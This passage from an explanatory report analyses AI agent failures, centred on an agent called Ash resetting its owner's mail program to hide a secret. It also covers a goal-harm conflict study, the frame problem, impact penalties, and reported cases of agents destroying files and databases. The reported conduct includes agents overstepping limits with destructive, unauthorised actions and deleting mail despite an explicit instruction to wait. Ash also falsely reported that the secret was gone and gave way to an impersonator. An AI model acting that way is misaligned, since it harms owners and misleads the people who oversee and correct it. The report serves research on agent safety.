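3. It gave this objective more weight than its owner's interest in a working mail program.
4. It ran the reset for this reason.

Ash did accept the commitment, though it attached limits that presumably didn't include wrecking its own mail setup.

It is much less clear that Ash turned secrecy into an objective. Shapira first asked Ash not to talk about something, which was a constraint, and later asked it to delete the email, which was an objective. Because Shapira asked for both, we don't need to suppose that the agent itself changed "don't tell" into "remove every trace".

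Ash's mention of the secret on Discord is also evidence, though only weak, that Ash cared little about secrecy. An agent trying to minimize the chance of disclosure would be unlikely to announce that it had something to hide, but Ash may not have realized who could read the channel. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often failed to keep track of this.

Before Ash sacrificed its owner's mail program, it passed over the first request for a reset, looked for other options, called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation. If secrecy had outweighed everything else, Ash would have had no reason to wait once it had found a method it expected to work. Its hesitation suggests that it gave some weight to the damage and that Shapira's approval led it to go ahead.

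To know whether secrecy caused the reset, we would need to see what Ash does without a secret to keep. Shapira could have pushed just as hard for Ash to delete a newsletter. If Ash had still reset its email, the secret would have made no difference. The opposite test would have given Ash a secret to keep and the same reset available, without anyone asking it to delete anything. The researchers ran neither test. They write that the case "does not establish the presence of a value conflict", although they consider it consistent with a tension between secrecy and obedience.

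The best evidence for the secrecy explanation is Ash's Moltbook post from the next day. In it, Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" and presented the episode as confirmation that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". Shapira and colleagues compare this with research on human misconduct, which finds that people do harm more easily when they have a moral justification for it.

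But Ash wrote the post after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the reset.

 The post also advertised the secret's existence a second time, which is odd behavior for an agent that puts secrecy first.

### Obedience under pressure

The rival explanation is that Ash did what an insistent person asked. This fits the sequence well, since Shapira requested the deletion, kept pushing instead of accepting the weaker options, asked for the reset and approved it twice. It also fits the agents' general tendency to ask people for detailed instructions and rarely act on their own initiative, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

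Ash's handling of other people's mail also suggests that it had no strong general drive to protect confidential information. Another researcher blamed Ash for some lost emails, claimed to be running out of time and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent a file with 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher, and later sent the text of nine unrelated emails. Nobody had asked Ash to keep these messages secret, so it broke no promise, but such a drive should have made it hesitate.

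A separate case, which the paper calls "Agent Harm", shows what pressure could do to Ash without any promise of secrecy. Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained, and Ash apologized and offered to remove the name. That would have been a proportionate fix, but Alex dismissed it and kept demanding more. Ash then made a series of larger concessions:

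- It let Alex see the full document.
- It deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files.
- It showed Alex a record of what it had deleted.
- It agreed to leave the Discord server, which it had no power to do, because only an administrator could remove it.

Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made it vulnerable to this treatment. Each time Alex rejected a remedy, Ash looked for a bigger one. The email case escalated in the same way, from partial workarounds to the reset.

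Ash's behavior here fits deference to its owner better than an overriding commitment to make amends. Ash had admitted a wrong and promised to put it right, which could support the commitment explanation, because such a promise can become a goal with no end point if the injured person decides when it has been kept. But Wendler ended the episode with one message, telling Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay, and an overriding goal to make amends should have survived that message.

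Ash did refuse to delete its main memory file, even when Alex offered forgiveness in return and another agent argued that wiping it would do no real harm. But this refusal depended on who seemed to be asking. A few days later, a researcher posing as Wendler in a new private channel got Ash to delete all of its memory and instruction files.

These cases make obedience under pressure the more likely explanation for the reset. Secrecy may still have contributed by making the request look legitimate, since Shapira appeared to be protecting a password and Ash had promised to help. If secrecy was the cause, owners should word commitments as constraints and make clear that they have limited weight, but who can approve a drastic action matters more if the cause was pressure.

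### Three things the agents lacked

Shapira and colleagues identify three missing elements that could explain failures like this one.

The agents had no stakeholder model, meaning a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they are talking to, who else their actions affect and what they owe each person. They tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". This is the most useful of the researchers' explanations for the reset. Ash recognized that the action was drastic and asked before going ahead, as a careful agent should, but it asked Shapira, who had nothing to lose, and nobody consulted Wendler, who would lose a mail program.

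The researchers think this problem is partly built into language models. Instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text, so a line that names the owner is easy to imitate. A harness could avoid part of the problem by sending every request for approval to the owner's verified account. The model would then need to recognize that an action requires approval, but not work out who is entitled to give it.

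The agents also had no self-model to tell them when a task exceeded their competence. Shapira and colleagues use coauthor Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined subtasks, and one at level 3 can also recognize when it should hand over to a person. The researchers judged that their agents understood their situation at level 2 but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. For example, when Shapira's team asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In the email case, a better self-model might have led Ash to say that it could neither delete the message nor confirm that it was gone.

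Finally, the agents had no reliable private place to deliberate. OpenClaw can hide a model's reasoning from the chat, but the agent can still reveal sensitive information in the files it writes or the messages it posts, as Ash did with its remark about replying silently. The researchers doubt that a private workspace would be enough, because an agent also has to know who can read each of its channels. The lack of a private place explains the leak, and perhaps why Shapira asked for the deletion, but not why Ash went through with the reset.

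These are interpretations of a few cases. The researchers didn't test whether adding a stakeholder model or a self-model improved an agent's behavior. They also compare the reset with the frame problem, the old difficulty of representing what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. That problem concerns Ash's picture of its environment more than its priorities.

### Weighing a goal against a harm

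A controlled experiment can vary the importance of a goal and the severity of a harm separately, which nobody could do in the email case. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) does this with "goal-harm conflicts", in which the model can preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. The paper combines 14 goals with 18 harms to get 252 conflicts, with stakes that range from short delays to 100 deaths.

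The simplest version describes the conflict in a few lines and asks the model to answer with one of two letters. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Jaipersaud and Creager subtracted the score for refusing from the score for doing harm. If the difference is *d*, the model's probability of choosing harm over refusal is:

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

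A difference of zero means even odds, and a positive one favors harm.

They measured importance and severity separately. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, or which of two harms was more severe, and repeated this for many pairs. From the answers they calculated a single importance score *G* for each goal and a severity score *H* for each harm. These comparisons never paired a goal with a harm, so the researchers could then test whether the scores predicted the model's choices in the conflicts:

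*d* ≈ α + β₁*G* − β₂*H*

The three constants α, β₁ and β₂ are the same for every conflict. The formula explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. Goal importance alone explained 23%, and harm severity alone 30%. The effects are additive, so a more important goal shifts *d* toward harm by the same amount whatever the harm is. Allowing the two scores to interact raised the explained variation only to 59%.

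If a goal were strictly overriding, the severity of the harm would not matter, and the additive formula would fail. The results suggest that the model generally still weighs the goal against the harm. But an additive rule can produce something close to an overriding goal, because the probability of choosing harm changes little with *d* when that probability is near 100%. Suppose *d* is 1 for one goal and 5 for a more important one, so the model chooses harm 73% and 99.3% of the time. A more severe harm that lowers *d* by 1 reduces these figures to 50% and 98.2%. The model applies the same rule to both goals, but the greater severity barely changes its choices for the second.

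Jaipersaud and Creager then tested whether the model acts on its choice. They inserted one of the two answers into the transcript as if the model had given it, then asked for a tool call. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after the refusal. In this narrow setup, the earlier answer almost entirely determined the model's next action, but this may not hold for agents in general. In BLIND-ACT, for instance, o4-mini advised against a setting but applied it in the same turn.

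### Refusing and never reaching a decision

The response format also made a large difference. In short fictional scenarios based on 94 of the conflicts, the model chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to pick a tool call from a list of five. Testing a model only by having it describe what it would do may therefore underestimate how often it chooses harm when it has tools.

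The last experiments put the same 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox. In one version, the relevant messages were already open and the prompt included the information that the harmful action was the only way to save the model's goal. The model took this action in 45.3% of runs. When it had to infer which action would save the goal, the rate fell to 25.4%. When it also had to find the relevant messages itself, the rate was 2.8%.

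The model refused in only about 13% of the runs behind that last figure. Another 84% ended without either a harmful action or a refusal. Among the runs that did reach one of the two outcomes, roughly one in six was harmful. The low rate of harm therefore mostly reflects runs in which the model didn't get as far as a decision. A more capable agent would presumably find the messages more often, and might then do more harm even if its priorities were the same.

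Some of the undecided runs may have been good outcomes, since this category includes escalating to someone else or finding a safe alternative. The labels are also somewhat noisy. When one of the researchers checked 30 mailbox runs by hand, the judge model's label was right in 25.

Ash's situation was closest to the version that spelled out the harmful action, because a person was telling it what to do. But Ash also had harmless alternatives, such as suggesting a new password, and its commitment came from a conversation rather than an assigned goal. More importantly, all the results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. The method would work on other models, but the additive rule and the rates may not hold for them.

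### Commitments that disappear

A commitment can also have too little influence. In the best-known example, from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an OpenClaw agent to manage email. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but when Yue connected it to her real inbox, it deleted and archived hundreds of messages without permission, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

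Yue described the incident in posts on X, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. In her first post, she says that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and had to run to her Mac mini to stop it (Willison, 2026, *Quoting Summer Yue*). A later post gives the fuller instruction, which was to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". She explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her original instruction.

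Her account confirms the instruction and the deletions, but the cause is her own diagnosis, and she was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one but hadn't figured that part out yet.

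Compaction is a plausible explanation, because Wang and colleagues got the same kind of failure in their inbox experiment, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. The screenshots that Willison describes show three such messages over about two minutes, while the agent went on running commands with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Those messages were new, so the earlier compaction can't have removed them. Perhaps the harness held them until the model had finished what it was doing. If the model did receive them and carried on, this part of the incident was goal fixation.

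Agents can also lose or break commitments in other ways. An agent on the coding platform Replit made destructive changes during a code freeze. In a simulation described in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), some agents abandoned a standing safety duty after later messages argued against it.

Yue's instruction was a pure constraint, which summaries tend to omit while keeping the task. An owner might try to preserve the rule by rewriting it as an objective, such as "make sure that no important email is ever lost". This might survive compaction better, but it could also lead the agent to copy private mail elsewhere or stop the owner from deleting anything.

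## Knowing what else an action will change

An agent with sensible priorities can still do damage if it doesn't know what else its action will change. AI researchers ran into a version of this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. Shapira and colleagues compare Ash's email reset to it. Researchers have largely solved the original problem, which is about logic. The comparison better fits a broader problem that philosophers later gave the same name.

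### Why a logical description needs so many lines

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions in mathematical logic so that a computer could prove that a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person looks up a phone number and dials it to reach somebody. Their initial statements covered what the person would learn from the phone book, but the proof failed until they added that the person would still have a telephone after looking up the number and that the other party would still be at home.

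People take such things for granted, but a logical system can prove only what follows from the statements it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. One rule describes how painting an object changes its color, and another describes how moving it changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they are consistent with the move having changed its color. The system also needs statements that moving an object doesn't change its color and that painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call these frame axioms.

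Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so an agent needs many frame axioms, which state what each action doesn't change. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, estimate roughly 2 × *A* × *F* of them for *A* actions and *F* facts, or about 200,000 for an agent with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts to track. A general rule such as "blue things stay blue" can't replace these axioms, because it is false if somebody can paint blue things another color.

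### Reiter's solution

The computer scientist Ray Reiter found a much shorter description by going through the facts one at a time. For each fact, the designer lists everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false, and assumes that both lists are complete. If *do(a,s)* is the situation after action *a* in situation *s*, then for any fact *F*:

*F(do(a,s))* ≡ *P(a,s)* ∨ (*F(s)* ∧ ¬*N(a,s)*)

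In this formula, called a successor-state axiom, *P* means that the action makes *F* true, and *N* means that it makes *F* false. The symbols stand for "exactly when" (≡), "or" (∨), "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). *F* is true after the action exactly when either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if and only if someone dropped it and it is fragile, a bomb went off next to it, or it was already broken and the action wasn't a repair. The axiom doesn't mention painting or telephoning, but it still implies that neither breaks anything.

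The agent with 100 actions and 1,000 facts now needs 1,100 axioms, one for each fact and one for each action to specify when that action is possible. It also needs some statements that actions with different names are different actions. Each axiom stays short as long as few actions affect each fact.

The solution depends on conditions that rarely hold for a tool-using agent. The lists of causes must be complete, but nobody has written down everything that a reset command affects on a particular machine. Actions must always have their expected effects, but real commands sometimes fail. And all changes must come from named actions, although colleagues and background programs that the agent doesn't know about can also change things.

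Short axioms also don't make the reasoning short. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor-state axioms with solving only the representational part of the problem. The inferential part is to work out the result of an action without proving that each unaffected fact is still true. Most symbolic AI programs use what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that the action is known to change and leaving the rest of the database as it was.

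### The email reset as a formal example

Four facts are enough to describe Ash's reset:

- *Client(s)*: the mail program on Ash's machine is set up.
- *Message(s)*: the email with the password is on Proton's server.
- *OwnerReads(s)*: Wendler can read that email on Proton's website.
- *OwnerUses(s)*: Wendler can have Ash send and receive email.

Two of the facts get successor-state axioms:

*Client(do(a,s))* ≡ (*a* = install) ∨ (*Client(s)* ∧ *a* ≠ reset)

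*Message(do(a,s))* ≡ *Message(s)* ∧ *a* ≠ delete on server

The other two depend on these. If Wendler keeps the login to the website, and the mail program is Ash's only way to use email, then in every situation:

*OwnerReads(s)* ≡ *Message(s)*

*OwnerUses(s)* ≡ *Client(s)*

All four facts are true before the reset. A correct description gives the following results.

| Fact | After the reset | Why |
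|---|---|---|
| Mail program set up | False | The reset is an action that makes this false |
| Email on Proton's server | True | The reset isn't such an action for this fact |
| Owner can read the email | True | Depends only on the server copy |
| Owner can use email through Ash | False | Depends on the mail program |

Ash reported that the secret was gone, so it most clearly lacked the line about the server copy. That line is a frame axiom in the original sense, a statement that an action leaves something unchanged. Ash's wording may be a clue to the mistake, since it announced "Email account RESET completed" when it had reset only the setup on its own machine.

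Shapira and colleagues focus on a different effect of the reset. They write that Ash failed to realize that Wendler, its owner, would also be unable to use the email application once it was deleted. The evidence for this is weaker, because Ash called the reset "nuclear" and so apparently expected to destroy something, though it may not have realized that this would affect Wendler.

Assuming that an action changes nothing beyond its known effects would have prevented only one of these two mistakes. An agent that knows the reset removes the mail program would correctly conclude that the email is still on the server. But it would also conclude that Wendler can still use email through Ash, unless its description says that this access depends on the mail program. Under the same assumption, a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard would wrongly conclude that a spoon in the cup is still in the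 cupboard, because its instructions for moving cups don't mention spoons.

### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the wider problem famous in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't realize that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

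The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

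More knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines that the robot has the correct probability of every effect of its action, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find that number among all the others in time to use it. Dennett compares such a machine to a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff despite its knowledge of cliffs and gravity.

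Successor-state axioms don't solve this. An agent can use them to work out correctly how an action will affect the walls and the bomb, but they don't determine which of the two it should consider.

Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, thought the problem went deeper, because almost any fact could turn out to matter to almost any action. He called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". What matters also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the main result is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the main result is a bare patch of shelf. A designer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognize the context, which again requires picking out the relevant features.

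People don't solve this problem perfectly either. Dennett suggests that we avoid most disasters by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking our progress as we go, rather than by planning especially well. Fodor objects that such appeals to human limits don't explain how we decide what to ignore.

Some writers object to calling all of this the frame problem. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" reinterpretation. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that the term now covers objections to AI that are only superficially related. McCarthy, in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem and liked "prediction problem" for the wide one. Using separate names would have prevented much confusion, including some about Ash.

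### Does the comparison fit Ash?

Shapira and colleagues write that Ash followed its owner's instructions without understanding how its actions affected the broader system. (The request came from Shapira, who wasn't the owner.) They compare Ash to early rule-based systems, which needed countless explicit rules about what each action changes, and conclude that it lacked "an understanding of structural dependencies and common-sense consequences".

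The obvious objection is that a language model already has plenty of common-sense knowledge. If asked, the model behind Ash could very probably have explained that removing a mail program from one machine doesn't delete messages from the provider's server, without anyone having to write that down as a rule. On this view, Ash failed to use knowledge it already had.

The paper contains some support for this. When the researcher with the lost emails complained, apparently a day before the reset, Ash replied that its connection to Proton was failing and that Wendler would have to fix it, since this was "infrastructure I can't resolve myself". So Ash could state that its email depended on a link to an outside provider, and on its owner for repairs.

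The two endless background programs are a similar case. After Ash set them up to watch one file, a researcher asked what would happen with ten. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, conflicts over files, and programs that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

Shapira and colleagues also cite a "competence-performance gap" in research on how models reason about other people's minds. Models that do almost perfectly on basic questions about what someone believes often fail to use those answers when they make decisions.

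The best reply to the objection is that Dennett meant exactly this. R1 also knew that the bomb was on the wagon, and might well have answered correctly if asked where the bomb would be after it pulled the wagon out. But whoever asks that question has already picked out the one fact that matters, which is the hard part. Ash had to do this without help, in the middle of a conversation about how to get rid of an email. McCarthy makes the related point about the encyclopedia that knowledge does nothing without a mechanism that uses it. The basic agent loop has nothing that makes the model check what else depends on the thing it is about to delete.

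The reply justifies the comparison with the wide problem, but not the one with rule-based systems. Those systems failed because nobody had given them the facts, whereas Ash probably had the facts and didn't use them. Tool-using agents also usually fail like R1, by acting too soon, and rarely like R1D1 and R2D1, which were still thinking when the bomb went off.

A mistaken model of the environment can therefore take two forms. If *T̂* is what the agent would predict when asked, the agent can have a wrong *T̂*, or it can have a correct one and never consult it before acting. Giving the agent facts helps when *T̂* is wrong, but a well-timed question may be enough when it is already correct. The reflective prompt in BLIND-ACT may have helped by prompting agents to consult a correct *T̂*, though it may also have changed how much weight they gave to the task.

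### Side effects and proportionality

A side effect is a change that an action causes but that isn't part of the goal. An action's side effects are the differences between the state after the action and the state if the agent had done nothing, except for the changes the user asked for. In Ash's reset, the side effects were the loss of the mail program and the owner's loss of its use. New mail that arrived in the meantime doesn't count, because it would have arrived anyway.

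Most useful actions have some side effects, so the question is whether they are in proportion to the task. Let *p(a)* be the chance that action *a* achieves the task, *w* the proper value of the task, and *C(a)* the expected cost of the side effects. The net value of the action is:

*U(a)* = *p(a)* × *w* − *C(a)*

An action is proportionate if *U(a)* is above zero and no other available action has a clearly higher *U*. Suppose *w* is 1, losing the mail program lowers *U* by 0.5, and Ash is certain that the reset will remove the secret. Then the reset has a net value of 0.5, which is better than doing nothing. But asking Shapira to change the password might have had a 90% chance of working and done almost no harm, for a net value of about 0.9. So the reset was disproportionate even if Ash was right about the server. Because Ash was wrong, *p* was zero and the reset's net value was −0.5.

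The hard part is *C(a)*, because users don't list everything they would hate to lose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this the problem of negative side effects. In its example, a robot carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase. If the robot's objective mentions only the box, the robot has no reason to protect the vase and would break it to save a second. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't do this for every object. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest a general penalty for changing the environment.

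### Two measures of impact

Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalizes an agent for cutting off future states. Let *R(x; y)* be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. If *s′* is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty in state *s* is:

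*d(s; s′)* = average over all states *y* of max(*R(s′; y)* − *R(s; y)*, 0)

Breaking a vase has a large penalty because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. Moving the vase has a small penalty because the robot can put it back. Resetting a mail program falls in between, since somebody can reinstall it, but only with a lot of work.

Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing can lead it to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so a robot designed to match that baseline can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare each action with doing nothing at that step, rather than with doing nothing from the start.

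Attainable utility preservation looks at what the agent is able to achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers choose some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them. Let *Qᵢ(s,a)* be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The penalty is:

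Penalty(*s,a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ(s,a)* − *Qᵢ(s,∅)*| / Σᵢ *Qᵢ(s,∅)*

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus *c* times the penalty, where *c* sets how cautious it is.

Suppose an agent like Ash has three auxiliary goals: sending an email, reading new mail and posting on Discord. The figures are its chances of achieving each one.

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After the reset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
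| Send an email | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Read new mail | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Post on Discord | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The penalty for the reset is 1.7 / 2.5 = 0.68. If the agent expects a task reward of 1 from the reset and *c* is 1, the reset scores 0.32. Asking for a password change has an expected reward of 0.9 and changes none of the three chances, so it scores 0.9 and the agent chooses it. None of the auxiliary goals mentions Wendler or the value of a working mail program.

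In Turner and colleagues' experiments in small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents more careful. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, so an agent would be penalized for giving itself administrator rights. But the penalty measures only what the agent itself could do, so it may miss the destruction of something that only the owner uses, unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on that thing too.

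Every such measure also depends on how the designers describe the environment. In Fodor's example, every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on, so switching it off changes a fact about every particle. A measure that counted fridgeons would rate this as catastrophic, and one that left out backups would record no harm from deleting them.

### Why an impact measure needs predictions

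An agent can use an impact penalty to choose an action only if it can predict what the action will do. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the reset will delete one email and leave the mail program working. It then predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 after the reset, the same as after doing nothing. With the same formula and value of *c* as before, the penalty is now zero, the reset scores 1, and the agent prefers it to asking for a password change.

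So an impact measure mainly corrects the agent's priorities. It gives the agent a reason to avoid damage that its task doesn't mention, but the agent still has to foresee that damage. It may also help a little with the problem of relevance, because the auxiliary goals give the agent a fixed list of things to check before each action. For example, an agent that has to estimate whether it could still send email after a reset may notice that the reset would prevent it.

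In grid worlds, agents can learn these predictions by trying the same actions many times and breaking simulated vases. Learning what a reset does by repeatedly wiping a real mailbox would be unacceptable, so a language model has to predict the effect from what it already knows or use a separate model trained to predict it.

Side effects are easier to measure after the fact. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that does this for language model agents doing everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. Its tests examine the apps' databases at the end of a task, both for the changes the user wanted and for unexpected ones, which the researchers call collateral damage. An agent fails if it makes the right payment but also alters something it had no reason to touch. The method works because the designers control the whole simulated environment and know which changes each task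 allows. A similar check on Ash's machine would have revealed the missing mail setup only after the reset, and would have revealed nothing about the copy at Proton unless it also covered Proton's server.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes an impact penalty one of the agent's five separate objectives, which also include deference to people and truthfulness, and ranks the task reward below the others. The penalty is a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the agent's beliefs about the environment, so it suits tool-using agents, which never see the full state. But an agent that is wrongly confident that a command will change little would still calculate a low penalty.

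## Mistaken beliefs behind destructive actions

Between July 2025 and July 2026, people reported that AI agents had destroyed their files or databases during ordinary work. In many of these incidents, the agent was wrong about one specific thing, such as whether a folder existed or which database an address pointed to. The table sorts these mistaken beliefs into six types. "Production" means the live system that users rely on, as opposed to a test or staging copy.

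| Type | Question | Main example | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Did the last command work? | Gemini CLI's file loss, July 2025 | The new folder was missing |
| Identity | Is this production or a test copy? | A website's database, July 2026 | It was the live database |
| Reach | What does this credential, identifier or command cover? | PocketOS, April 2026, and DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | It covered production |
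| Dependence | What relies on this? | Ash's email reset, February 2026 | The owner's email relied on the mail program |
| Reversibility | Is there a separate backup? | Replit, July 2025 | An earlier version still existed |
| Success | Did the action achieve the goal? | Ash's email reset | The email was still on the server |

In the earlier notation, most of these are errors about the state *s*, including the state an action has just produced, while errors about reach concern the transition *T*. The types overlap. For instance, someone who doesn't know that deleting a database also deletes its backups will be wrong about whether the deletion is reversible.

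### Confessions and other evidence

After an accident, people tend to ask the agent why it acted as it did, and the model can reply with a convincing account of a belief it never had. It generates this reply after the damage, and the question usually implies that it did something wrong. The replies can be dramatic. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, told its user "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". News stories often call such replies confessions.

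In a Hacker News discussion of the Gemini case, which the website frontpage reproduces, programmers argued about whether a model can explain its past actions. One suggested making up a history of actions and asking a model why it took them, and predicted that it would invent reasons. Another replied that a model can at least read the session record, often much faster than a person can. A confession may therefore help establish which commands ran, but it is poor evidence of why the agent ran them. The agent's commands, the outputs it had already received, and what it wrote before it acted are better evidence.

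Like Anthropic's list of unintended actions, these incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people rarely post about jobs that ended normally. They don't show which type of mistake is most common either, since a company's deleted database gets far more attention than a duplicated folder. Most reports also rely on one user's description of what happened.

### Moving files into a missing folder

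In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, whom Slashdot describes as a product lead at a cybersecurity firm and not a developer, asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents to a new folder. The session went roughly like this:

1. Gemini CLI correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
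2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, for a folder called "anuraag_xyz project" one level up.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which should move every file in the current folder into the new one.
4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its changes. It couldn't find the files either.

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes Gupta's analysis. The `mkdir` command had failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. According to the analysis, when the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file instead of moving it. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last.

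The explanation's claim that files were overwritten is doubtful. Gupta wrote that AI had helped with the analysis and that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line. One programmer on Hacker News said that this `move` command would have stopped with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the new folder's name, and the session's output showed no such file. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before overwriting unless it runs inside a batch script. PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, has its own move command, which according to Microsoft renames the first file and then reports an error.

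Nobody has firmly established what happened to the files, but Gemini CLI's false belief is much clearer. It assumed that the destination folder existed and moved files there without checking. It could have read the result of the `mkdir` command or listed the parent folder. Gemini CLI said repeatedly that it could see only the project folder, so it may have been unable to look at the destination. In that case, it should have chosen a destination it could see.

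*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a 2026 report on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, is a firmer example of files overwriting one another. A user asked the agent to rename photos and keep the number in each filename. The agent wrote a loop for bash, a common command-line program, but the Mac was running a different one, zsh. In zsh, the variable that should have held each photo's number was empty, so every photo got the same new name and replaced the previous one, leaving only one of the 883 files.

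The whole loop ran in a single tool call, so the agent observed nothing between the first rename and the last. If it had renamed two photos and then counted the files, it would have found the mistake after losing only one photo.

Agents also sometimes believe that an action failed when it succeeded. In *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a Cursor user describes an agent that repeated commands because it believed they had failed. The user noticed that the terminal window sometimes showed no output and wondered whether the agent was getting none either. If so, the harness caused the false belief. Repeating a command might only create a second folder, but it could also pay a bill twice.

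### Production used as a scratch database

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database while reworking the site in July 2026. The developer allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with the program that uses it.

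The damage came from the Prisma command `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved list of changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma then reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the saved list was out of date and didn't include them. Backups restored some of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the rest from other sources.

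Antipov describes this as mistaking production for a temporary environment, but the command fits another explanation equally well. The agent may have known that the address belonged to the live database but not that Prisma would empty it. The word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. If so, the agent misunderstood the command, and telling it "this is production" wouldn't have corrected that. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from a security company, gives the same account, but it also relies on the developer's claims.

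Prisma, the company behind the tool, describes a simpler identity error. A user asked an agent to change one field, and the agent deleted 87 tables because the project's settings file pointed at the production database. The tool didn't check which database it was connected to. Prisma also blames its own data-loss warning because the message includes the name of the option that turns it off.

An accurate warning may not help an agent that is wrong about which system it is acting on. If the agent believes the database is a test copy, it will already consider the outcome in "all data will be lost" harmless. Mistaking a real system for a simulated one, as models did in some of the 2026 cybersecurity tests, similarly makes real damage seem harmless.

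### What PocketOS's token and volume covered

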